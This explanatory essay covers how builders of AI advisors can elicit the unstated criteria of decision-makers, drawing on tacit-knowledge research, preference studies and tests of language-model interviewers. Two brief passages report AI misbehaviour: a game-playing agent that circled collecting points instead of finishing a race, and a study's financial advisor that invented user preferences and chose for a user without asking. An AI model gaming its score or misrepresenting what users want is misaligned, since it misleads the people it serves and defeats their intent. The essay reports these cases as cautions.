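# Capturing the Unstated Preferences of Decision-Makers in AI Advisors

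## AI advisors and the preferences people leave unstated

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends a decision or comments on one. The decision-maker is the person or group who makes the decision and answers for it. A foundation might use an AI advisor to comment on grant applications, a company to compare job candidates or investments, and a ministry to weigh policy options. The advice is useful only so far as it fits what the decision-maker is looking for.

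People give incomplete descriptions of what they want. A criterion is a feature of the options that affects which one they choose, and its weight is how much it counts relative to other criteria. Decision-makers apply criteria they never mention, and they talk at length about criteria that carry little weight when they choose. An unstated preference is one that affects the decision but that nobody expresses, for whatever reason. New committee members and outside consultants face the same problem, but a new colleague can learn these preferences by sitting in for a year, while an AI advisor has only the material its builders supply.

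Most such advisors use a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Builders can fit the model to a particular decision-maker in two ways. Prompting means giving the model material each time it is used, such as a description of the criteria, minutes of meetings, and past cases with their outcomes. This doesn't change the model, and anyone with access can read and edit the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's numerical parameters. The builders run the model through many examples, such as past proposals paired with the decisions on them, and adjust the parameters until its outputs are closer to the examples. A fine-tuned model can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but people can't identify those patterns by reading the parameters.

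### Proposals to copy a decision-maker's judgement

The consultancy McKinsey promotes the idea for companies under the name "executive AI". *AI can help companies preserve CEO decision-making expertise, improve organisational efficiency*, an ANI wire story in the Tribune, describes software that turns a chief executive's documents, emails, meeting notes and other work records into a knowledge base for the whole company. The software flags matters that need the leader's attention, records patterns in how the leader decides, supports decisions as they arise, tests strategies from different perspectives, and learns from results.

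McKinsey's case study describes a chief executive who had attended 1,800 meetings in a year. Nearly 500 of them ended without a decision and needed follow-up. McKinsey reports that within a few months of the company adopting the system, 30 per cent more decisions were ready for approval when first presented, and staff escalated far fewer matters to the top. The company also produced about 100 reusable documents on leadership standards that had been largely unwritten.

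McKinsey has a commercial interest in this kind of project, and ANI's account mentions neither a comparison company nor any check of the hundred documents against the executive's later decisions. The increase in proposals ready for approval could mean that staff had learned the executive's criteria, or only that they had prepared better papers. The hundred documents are more revealing because, if the account is right, a whole company had been working to standards that hardly anyone had written down.

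Other consultancies and executives describe similar systems. BCG's *AI for CEOs* (2026) recommends "sparring partners" trained on an executive's priorities, decision history and mental models. Jim O'Leary, who runs the North American business of a large communications agency, told Andrew Edgecliffe-Johnson in *Agentic brains and 'digital gardeners'* (2025) that he had asked his team for "a digital version of my brain". The team first interviewed him about everything he did from getting up to going to bed and broke his day down into small tasks, then built, among other tools, an agent meant to challenge his ideas. But a list of tasks can leave out the criteria an executive applies to them. For example, it might record that he reviews draft memos every morning but not what makes him send one back.

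Chris Leong, who works on AI safety, worries instead that AI systems will become powerful before anyone knows how to make them give wise advice. His *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four remedies: imitating people the builders consider wise, training a model directly on human ratings of its wisdom, developing a theory of wisdom and building from it, and selecting suitable remarks from a fixed collection of wise ones. Leong favours imitation. In his rough plan, the builders take a model trained on internet text and fine-tune it on progressively more serious writing and discussion, then on material from all the people they have chosen to imitate. Finally, they make a separate version for each of those people.

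He argues for imitation largely because it is easier to check whether a given person would say something than whether it is wise. Builders can ask the person or, for a historical figure, hold back some of the writings and test how well the model predicts them. With a living person, they can also ask the questions whose answers the model is least sure of, point out apparent contradictions, and request a full chain of reasoning even on matters so basic that the person would normally skip it. That last request is aimed at unstated preferences, but it can reveal only those the person is able to spell out.

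Leong calls his assessments "hot-takes" and reports no experiment. He concedes that good enough data may be hard to get and that the wisest people may decline to take part. An exchange in the comments on the Alignment Forum post *Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI* raised the further difficulty that training might push the imitation towards what its builders think the person would say. If the builders know the person mainly through public statements, they will not notice what the imitation lacks.

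### An invented grant committee

The example from here on is an invented committee of five people that funds research projects. It keeps recordings of its meetings and files on 40 past proposals, including the decision on each. In the recordings, the members constantly talk about novelty. They almost never mention their reluctance to fund a project that would end if one person fell ill or left, although their decisions reflect it.

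Suppose a team builds an advisor for this invented committee from the recordings alone. A proposal arrives for a highly original instrument that only the applicant knows how to build, and the advisor ranks it first. The committee rejects it in ten minutes, saying it "doesn't feel ready". The team now knows that the recordings left something out, but how they should respond depends on why nobody had said it.

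### Why a preference goes unstated

Some criteria are too obvious to mention. No member of the invented committee has ever said that a project must still be unfinished when the money arrives. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist of science Harry Collins describes this kind of gap among physicists. He calls it mismatched salience, meaning that one party does not realise that the other needs to hear something, and the other does not know what to ask. Telling the members to list everything that would rule out a proposal, however obvious and even if the list becomes tedious, should bring out a criterion of this sort.

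Forgetting a criterion looks similar but needs a different test. A member of the invented committee, asked for her criteria, names novelty, method and budget. She leaves out access to data, although she has voted down two proposals over it. Telling her to be complete helps little, because she cannot list what she is not thinking of. Showing her a list of a dozen possible criteria should help, because she will recognise "access to data" as one of hers when she sees it. Several of the dozen should be irrelevant, to detect members who tick everything.

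#### Knowledge that exists only in practice

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension*, his classic account of knowledge that is hard to put into words, from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Similarly, a tacit preference is an unstated preference that its holder applies but cannot readily put into words. One member of the invented committee has read work plans for twenty years. Her marks are consistent, but when she marks a plan down, her explanation ("it reads thin") does not enable a colleague to mark plans the same way.

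Collins's sapphire case is instructive because physicists could settle the dispute by measurement. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal describes how long it keeps ringing once set vibrating. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. In 1998, members of a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow. Over three weeks, the Glasgow team tried 20 ways of suspending a Russian crystal he had left behind and reached about 20 million. He later checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was poorer than he had said. In June 1999, after another week of working together in Glasgow, the physicists measured a Q above 100 million for the first time outside Russia.

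Part of the skill was in hanging the crystals. The Russians used a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, and Collins writes in a summary of the paper that the exact method was too subtle to describe. He also says that knowledge can pass between two people without either noticing, as when the experienced physicist does something a certain way without realising that it matters and the visitor copies the habit.

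Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. According to a description of Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do but its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of its language or the understanding that lets a cyclist cope with traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that the relational kind is tacit "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping it secret or does not realize that anyone needs to be told. Polanyi's example of recognizing faces is different because people cannot describe how they do it.

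He adds that all three kinds look and feel alike to a learner, who has to spend time with the knower to acquire any of them. Anyone building an advisor has a similar problem, because they can't tell from the recordings why a criterion is missing. Collins thinks that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that no one can foresee a way to do so with collective knowledge. A committee's sense of what counts as a serious proposal in its field may well be collective in this way. His doubt is about explanation, however, and a model fine-tuned on past decisions might reproduce a judgement that nobody has explained. The committee would then have no text to check that judgement against.

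The word "tacit" is easily overused. Gourlay, writing on knowledge management, counts eight uses of "tacit knowledge" and proposes reserving the phrase for cases where people's behaviour clearly depended on knowledge they were unaware of having. This suggests a test for the member who reads work plans. The builders show her pairs of proposals that differ only in one detail of the work plan. If she consistently prefers one version but can neither name the detail nor pick it out from a list, her preference is tacit. If she picks it out at once, she just hadn't thought of it before.

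#### Preferences that people withhold

Members of the invented committee know that they are being recorded and that applicants may ask to hear the recordings. Nobody will say on the recording that a certain professor's teams tend to fall apart, or that a colleague's former students have had enough money. Concealment comes first on Collins's 2001 list of what a laboratory visit brings to light, though he finds it of little philosophical interest. It matters a good deal for an advisor, because better questions will not get members to reveal what they are hiding while they are still being recorded.

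A confidential interview or an anonymous form might reveal whether a member is withholding a criterion. If she names it there but not in the meeting, she was withholding it. If she does not name it, that proves little, because she may not believe the promise of confidentiality. If she does name it, builders who copy it into a prompt create the written record she wanted to avoid.

#### Preferences that do not exist yet

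Sometimes a decision-maker has no preference to state. Suppose the invented committee receives its first request to maintain existing software for ten years. Its members have never had to weigh upkeep against novelty, and they have no view on how to do so until they must choose.

According to the theory of constructed preferences, people often form their preferences as they answer a question, so equivalent ways of asking lead to systematically different answers. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over one with a small chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Both methods should have ranked the bets the same way. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) drew this general conclusion from such findings and asked in what sense preferences exist if their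 order depends on the method used to elicit them.

People can form preferences while using an AI system. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes MeetMate, a scheduling assistant that proposes a meeting time, which the user either accepts or objects to in ordinary language. A language model translates the objection into a formal constraint, and a separate program searches for a new time that satisfies all the constraints so far. In the paper's example, a user may realise that she wants a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of back-to-back meetings. In a study with a prototype, participants constructed their preferences while judging the suggestions. An advisor's first recommendation can therefore shape the preferences it later acts on.

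Such preferences may also fade. As people decide between options, they tend to rate the features of the one they choose more highly and the features of the one they reject less highly. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that these shifts were gone after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand without committing to them for later ones. To check for this, the builders put the software question to the committee in two equivalent wordings and repeat it a week later. Answers that change with the wording or the date suggest a preference that is still forming, whereas a tacit preference should remain stable even though its holder cannot explain it.

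#### Telling the causes apart

The invented committee's reluctance about one-person projects could have any of these origins, and the origin may differ between members. One member may think the point too obvious to raise, while another thinks it rude to raise in front of colleagues. The table shows the expected results of four probes for each origin.

| Why a member never mentions one-person projects | Lists everything, even the self-evident | Chooses between matched proposals, and again a week later | Sees the criterion on a list | Speaks in confidence |
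|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too obvious | Includes it | Steady choices | Picks it out | No change |
| Did not come to mind | Omits it | Steady choices | Picks it out | No change |
| Known only in practice | Omits it | Steady choices | Unsure, or denies it | No change |
| Withheld on purpose | Omits it | Steady in private | Passes over it | Names it |
| Not yet formed | Omits it | Choices shift | Answer depends on the wording | Answer depends on the wording |

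These expectations follow from the definitions, and no experiment has tested them, so results from real members will be less clear. The free listing and the matched proposals have to be the first probes, because once a member has seen "depends on one person" on a list, she will look for it in every proposal.

### What an advisor could aim at

Even a correct diagnosis leaves open what the advisor should match. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six main things that an AI agent acting on a person's behalf might align with. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the invented committee.

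| Target | Gabriel's definition: the agent does... | For the invented committee |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I instruct it to do | Rank the proposals by novelty, as the committee asked |
| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | Find novel projects that have a fair chance of working |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour reveals I prefer | Rank as the 40 past decisions suggest, with one-person projects low |
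| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | Rank as the members would if they knew how often one-person projects fail |
| Interests | what is best for me, objectively speaking | Recommend what serves the committee best, whatever its members think |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Treat applicants fairly too, including those who cannot afford a team |

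Following instructions literally is the option that the fewest people defend. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes an AI agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. An advisor that follows instructions literally treats the words as a complete statement of what the person wants, so if it reads "novel" literally, it will rank the one-person instrument first every time. Serving the person's intention requires far more background knowledge. Gabriel points out that an AI system may need to understand the culture, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. Intentions can also be misinformed or harmful, even when they are clearly expressed.

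Revealed preferences are the wants that a person's choices suggest, given assumptions about how the person chooses. They could let an AI advisor learn what people want without relying on what they say. Gabriel's technical objection is that many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour. If the one-person projects in the committee's files were also the cheapest, refusing to fund them could reflect a reluctance to depend on one person or a reluctance to make small grants. Past choices also give little guidance on situations that have rarely arisen.

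His moral objections go further. He argues that people choose things that harm them, sometimes out of ignorance or addiction, and that they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little learn not to want much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, for similar reasons. It gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it or acting on any of their values.

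Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but someone has to decide what the correction is, and Gabriel observes that the exercise is then no longer strictly empirical. A fully informed person may also still want to hurt someone. Using people's interests instead handles this problem better but leaves open whose interests count. Gabriel prefers principles that combine direction by the user with limits on what the AI may do, though he admits that it is difficult to say which principles these are and who gets to choose them.

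An advisor has an easier task than Gabriel's agent because the committee still makes the decision and can object to a bad recommendation. Expressed intentions seem like the minimum an advisor should follow, and informed preferences seem like a reasonable aim. Past choices are evidence about both. The advisor should raise interests and values that the members have not brought to the decision themselves, rather than silently apply them. For example, it can point out that a ranking counts against applicants without staff and let the committee decide whether that matters.

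Values, the last of the six targets, are also the least precise. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel defines them too vaguely to be useful. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria of choice that people do not hold merely as a means to something else. Distinguishing values from means is useful well beyond moral questions. Members of the invented committee may care about novelty for its own sake, but they presumably object to lone researchers only because they fear paying for work that nobody will finish. An advisor that has recorded only "avoid projects led by one person" will mark down a project whose lone leader has trained a deputy, even though the committee would have been happy to fund it.

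### Whether an unstatable preference is only a habit or a bias

A serious objection to copying preferences that the members cannot state is that there may be no reason behind them, only habit or prejudice, and an advisor that copies a prejudice will make it look like expertise. Gabriel warns that an AI system which responds to preferences alone may be acting on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. In the invented committee, reluctance about one-person projects would most disadvantage applicants from small institutions, who often have no team. The reluctance might even have begun as a low opinion of small institutions, with the concern about staffing added later.

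As a general claim, though, the objection fails because people can have a reason that they cannot produce on request. It plainly fails for criteria that people find too obvious to mention, forget to list or keep to themselves, because they are able to state those. It also fails for some tacit knowledge. The Moscow physicists could not fully describe how they hung their crystals, but their method worked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so the preferences are informative about those things and can stand in for them, but are not what an AI system should ultimately serve. On that view, an unexplained pattern in the committee's decisions is worth investigating, and the reason behind it may be good or bad.

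A grant committee has no instrument like the physicists' to settle the question, but it can still test whether the members' reluctance goes away when the supposed reason for it is removed. The builders show the members a one-person project, then the same project with a deputy who could take over. Adding the deputy should raise the marks if the members were worried about unfinished work, but not if they mark down lone leaders out of habit. To look for bias, the builders change only the applicant's institution and keep the project and staffing the same. If the marks change, the members are responding to the institution itself, which few of them would want to defend.

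The files also show whether the one-person projects that the committee funded collapsed more often than the rest. If they did, its caution has some basis, but the committee never learns what would have happened to the projects it refused. These checks can miss a prejudice. A prejudiced member may relent once a deputy appears, because the deputy reassures her about an applicant she had no good reason to doubt. The checks can show whether a preference responds to reasons. Somebody must then describe the pattern to the members before they can judge whether the reasons are good enough for an advisor to act on.

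## Asking decision-makers for their criteria

The simplest way to learn what decision-makers want is to ask them to list their criteria. A list is quick to write and easy to put into a prompt, but people tend to leave out about half of what they later say matters to them.

### How much people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied business students facing decisions about their own careers. In each of three studies, participants first wrote down all the objectives that mattered to them, meaning the things they wanted from the decision. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30 possible objectives and matched these to their own lists, to separate the objectives they had produced themselves from those they had only recognised. Finally, they ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

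In Study 1, MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. In Study 2, executive MBA students did the same but ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had come up with on their own. The students in Study 3 were still looking for a summer internship. The researchers gave them a week to think, sent a reminder after about three days and encouraged them to consult other people.

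| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives they produced themselves (average) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they only recognised (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their single most important objective | 10% | 35% | No ranking |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | No ranking |

Participants considered the objectives they had missed nearly as important as the ones they had produced. In Study 3, they rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had produced and 6.8 to those they had only recognised. Lack of effort does not explain the gaps. If some people had not tried, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most additional objectives, and in Study 1 they did not. Spending a week thinking about a real decision they were facing didn't help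 people much either.

One of the researchers, Ralph Keeney, had seen something similar at the disc-drive maker Seagate. In 1995, he began helping the company set objectives for a new software business, which it had put together from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half.

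The managers agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the business wanted. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the student studies provide, because an executive can accept a colleague's objective without having held it before. But it is useful evidence that builders who interview only a committee's chair will probably miss much of what the other members want.

### Whether the master list suggests the answers

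Someone who sees "alumni support" on a list may tick it because it sounds sensible, even if it never affected her choice. If so, the studies exaggerate how much people forget. Bond and colleagues reply that the participants were anonymous and had little reason to look thorough, and that people would be unlikely to give high ratings to items they had ticked just to look thorough. The students also left about half of each master list unticked.

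In Study 3, the email asking students to rate the importance of objectives included a bogus one, mentoring other employees, which no student had mentioned. It received an average rating of 2.9, while improving communication skills, an ordinary objective that only five students had ticked, received 4.7. Students therefore did not rate everything highly. But the bogus objective had never been on the master list, so its rating could not show whether students had ticked items too freely.

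The matching step introduced an error in the other direction, because participants sometimes matched too generously. One student had written that she wanted multicultural and multidisciplinary coworkers, and she matched this to "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers". The analysis therefore credited her with an objective that she had arguably missed. Bond and colleagues think such matches made the participants' own lists look more complete than they were.

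Participants probably already held many of the objectives they recognised, but the studies don't show how many. Bond and colleagues did not compare the ticked objectives with the students' actual choices, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions. A builder should therefore treat a ticked criterion as a candidate and check it with matched proposals. A member who ticks "public engagement" but gives proposals the same marks with and without it probably does not use it.

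### When people misreport their reasons

Asking people why they made a particular choice is riskier than asking what they want. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers raised it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their choice, so they offer a reason that seems plausible.

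The stocking study is an extreme case because the stockings were identical, so people had no real difference to report. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) used options that did differ. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13 per cent of these trials, and the researchers estimated detection at no more than 26 per cent even when they counted suspicions voiced later. This failure to notice is known as choice blindness. Some participants praised features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have.

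A grant committee spends longer on a proposal than these people spent on a face, and its members would surely notice if someone swapped the winning proposal for another. But they might still give a confident explanation that has little to do with why they voted as they did.

Explaining a preference can also change it. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. The other students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For students who gave reasons, the average was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler suggested that these students had focused on features that were easy to describe and adjusted their liking to fit.

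People who disagree with experts about jam aren't necessarily wrong. But a change in preference is still a problem for an advisor's builders, because asking a member for her reasons may replace the preference they want to learn. They should therefore collect her marks first.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended some uses of verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report information they are attending to, or have just attended to, but have to guess when asked about something they never attended to, such as the position of the stockings. On this view, researchers should ask people to think aloud as they work, or to recall their thoughts immediately afterwards, but not to explain themselves.

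Later evidence supports the distinction. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who did it silently. Thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on their performance, whereas describing or explaining their thoughts changed it, usually for the better.

The builders of the committee's AI advisor could ask members to think aloud while they read new proposals. "What are you looking at now?" is a safer question than "Why do you dislike it?" Thinking aloud can still miss a tacit preference if the member never notices the feature behind it. Even when she accurately reports noticing something, the builders can't tell from her report how much weight she gave it. Past decisions are better evidence of that.

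### Questions that recover more

#### Warnings, targets and categories

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for ways to get more complete lists of objectives. They began with students who had listed their objectives for buying a poster and then seen a longer list, and asked them why they had missed so many. Of the 78 usable answers, about 49 per cent said that the student had thought too narrowly and 36 per cent that they had not thought enough. Only 6 per cent said that the objectives were hard to put into words. Tacit preferences may still be common, because people can't report difficulty in describing preferences they don't know they have.

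The 2008 studies also produced evidence of narrow thinking. The researchers sorted each master list into four categories and found that people had produced many objectives in one category and very few in another. In Study 1, participants produced an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. An even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36, respectively.

The most effective remedy was to tell people that their lists were incomplete. In an experiment, 295 MBA students first listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship, then received one of six requests to add more. Students asked just to review their list and add anything missing added 0.55 objectives on average. Others read that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first and that the missing ones are just as important, and they added 2.77. Students who read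 the same warning and were asked for at least nine more objectives added 4.87. Students given a target rated the added objectives as highly, on average, as their original ones, which suggests that they were not padding their lists.

Categories helped less consistently. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed their objectives unaided, then went through headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They added an average of 4.5 objectives to their initial 7.25. But when a different group of students saw categories from the start, they wrote longer lists but missed no fewer of the objectives they later ticked, so part of the doctoral students' gain probably came from having a second try. In the experiment with warnings, adding categories to the warning made no reliable difference.

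Students who saw four sample objectives before writing their lists missed an average of 10.8 relevant objectives, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Bond and colleagues suggest that the examples fixed people's attention on similar items. A builder who opens an interview with "for example, do you care about novelty?" may therefore get mostly variations on novelty.

For groups, they recommend that each person first works alone and tries to roughly double their initial list. The group should talk and combine everyone's objectives only after that, because hearing other people's ideas can draw members away from their own. In the invented committee, each of the five members would write a list, read the warning, add to the list and go through some broad categories. The ready-made list of criteria would come last.

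#### Going through a past case

Working harder on a list of criteria will not help a member who recognises a weak proposal without knowing which signs she relies on. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described in 1989, an interviewer instead asks an expert to choose a difficult incident in which her judgement made a difference. She tells the story once without interruption, then works with the interviewer to build a timeline and mark the points where her understanding changed or she could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected, what she was trying to achieve and which other options she considered. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a novice would have missed or what would have changed her decision.

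Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with experienced neonatal intensive care nurses. The nurses tended to attribute their judgements to intuition, but their accounts of particular babies included specific signs of infection, some of which were not in the medical literature at the time.

The method relies on memory, so an expert may reconstruct what she must have thought instead of recalling it, especially if she knows how the case ended. Interviewing committee members soon after a meeting, with the proposal in front of them, would reduce this problem. Dramatic cases also may not reflect an expert's everyday judgements, so the builders could add a few ordinary ones.

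#### Comparing three cases

The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in the 1950s to study how people make sense of those around them. The interviewer presents three cases and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer gives a contrast in the person's own words, such as "could carry on without its leader" against "would stop". The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three until no new contrasts appear. The person then rates every case on every contrast, which produces a table with cases along one side and contrasts along the other.

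With the invented committee's files, the table could show that a member gives almost the same ratings for "solid" and "has more than one senior person", so she may be using two names for one criterion. The grid helps find criteria without the interviewer having to suggest any. It will also produce contrasts that don't affect decisions. For example, a member may point out that two projects are in physics and the third is in biology without caring about the difference. The interviewer therefore has to ask which side of each contrast she prefers and why it matters.

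#### A short exchange

Suppose the invented committee rejects the proposal for the original instrument that only the applicant can build, and one member says in the meeting that it doesn't feel ready. The next day, an interviewer from the team building the advisor asks her to go back through the proposal and tell him what she thought as she read it. She says she liked the idea and had the proposal near the top until she reached the work plan.

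"What did you see there?" he asks.

"The same initials next to every task."

He asks what she was thinking. She remembers wondering who would finish the instrument if the applicant fell ill. He then asks what would have kept the proposal near the top, and she says, "A second person who could build it, even part-time."

The interviewer has learned of a criterion that the recordings hardly mention, without bringing up staffing himself. She described something she had noticed when she answered about the initials, but her answer about a second person was a prediction, which he still has to test with matched proposals. He also has to interview the other four members, who may have rejected the instrument for different reasons.

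### Language models as interviewers

A skilled interviewer is expensive, and five committee members may each need several hours. A language model could conduct the interviews instead, adapting each question to the previous answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, using a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, question people in one of three ways: with open-ended questions, with yes-or-no questions, or with invented examples for them to judge.

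The experiments involved 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. After up to five minutes of questions, each participant judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read the interview and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each case. The score was the probability it had given to the participant's real answer. If the model put the chance of "yes" at 0.8 and the person said no, the score was 0.2.

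GATE's interviews led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the participant in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in every subject, although the moral questions had too few participants to establish a statistically significant difference. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

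For email addresses, the model's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. Li and colleagues say this could be due to chance, but some participants had also written rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An advisor that applied this rule literally would have rejected an address its user wanted to accept. Testing the predictions on new cases exposed the problem, which checking the paragraph alone would have missed.

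#### Interviews by an AI financial advisor

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested a harder kind of interview, where people may not understand the terms needed to express their preferences. They analysed results from 60 participants, who each played investors described in short stories. The stories implied preferences, such as regular dividends or tolerance of risk, without listing them. The advisor ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It asked questions until it judged that it had enough information, which typically took about five minutes, and then produced a profile.

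The researchers scored each profile by the share of the investor's intended preferences that it captured. The AI advisor averaged 0.70, compared with 0.85 for a human financial expert who interviewed three participants for each type of investor. Guessing would have scored 0.50. The AI advisor matched the expert at 0.78 with investors looking for growth, but scored only 0.53 with risk-taking investors, where the expert scored 0.89.

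Participants and the advisor both contributed to the errors. Some participants confused growth stocks, which people buy because they expect the company to expand quickly, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company is worth. The advisor also invented preferences. In slides on the study, Takayanagi and colleagues describe a user who asked for aggressive growth and was happy to take risks. The advisor recommended conservative, dividend-paying companies because the user had earlier mentioned liking "stable companies". When another user wavered between growth and value, the advisor settled on growth without asking.

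The participants then discussed four stocks with the advisor and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order. The average correlation was 0.11 without a profile, 0.48 when the advisor used a profile that captured more than half of the preferences, and −0.23 when it used a worse profile. Participants reported similar trust and satisfaction whether or not the advisor had a profile. A committee's approval of an advisor would therefore be poor evidence that the advisor has understood the committee.

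The figure for bad profiles needs some caution, because a participant who misunderstood the investor's story could have caused both the bad profile and the bad ranking. The small model also probably did worse than a current one would. Above all, the participants worked from a written story, so the study measured how well an interviewer could recover preferences that were already on paper and could not test whether one could recover tacit preferences.

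#### Simulated decision-makers

Studying real decision-makers is slow, and their true preferences are unknown. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, replaced them with language models playing parents, principals and school officials. An advisor had to assign ten San Francisco schools to three possible start times, which allows 59,049 different schedules. Each simulated person had a hidden formula for how good a schedule *s* was:

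U(*s*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*s*) + *w*₃*f*₃(*s*)

Here *f*₁ depends on the start time of one particular school. *f*₂ is 1 if the largest number of pupils starting at the same time stays below a limit, and 0 otherwise. *f*₃ does the same for the average change from current start times. The weights *w* add up to 1 and vary from person to person. The simulated people knew their formulas but were told to talk like a parent or principal. An advisor succeeded if it found a schedule with the highest possible U.

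With 436 simulated people, the researchers' best advisor succeeded in 16.7 per cent of cases after a single message and reply. It succeeded in 26.3 per cent when the people tried to say everything relevant in that message, and in 65.1 per cent after a full conversation. Many requests were incomplete until the person saw a proposal. For example, someone might ask for a later start, and only after seeing a schedule object that it had too many pupils starting at the same time. MeetMate's users also formed preferences while judging its suggestions.

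The advisor succeeded in 73.4 per cent of conversations with people who spoke precisely, but only 56.9 per cent with people who spoke vaguely. When the vague speakers could also tell only whether a schedule was perfect, with no hint about what was wrong, the advisor's success rate fell to 44.0 per cent. Background knowledge helped a great deal. A general-purpose chatbot with no briefing on the schools and no special tools succeeded in only 31.4 per cent of conversations.

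These results probably overstate what conversation can achieve with real people. The simulated people could check every schedule against their formulas and learn whether it was the best possible, which no committee member can do. Longer conversations also gave the advisor more attempts, and Drossman and colleagues counted the best schedule from each conversation. Simulated people may also differ from the people they represent. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4 in 2023, it matched real people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. A grant committee's judgements may be closer to the moral questions.

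#### Choosing the most informative question

Most of these interviewers let the language model decide what to ask. A more systematic approach is to calculate which question should reduce uncertainty the most. *BED-LLM* (2025) treats the user's preferences as an unknown, θ, assigns probabilities to its possible values, and updates those probabilities after each answer. The method needs no fine-tuning, which helps because builders rarely have data on a new user's preferences.

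The standard measure of a question's value is its expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*, it is

EIG(*q*) = H(θ) − Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) H(θ | *y*, *q*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left after an answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

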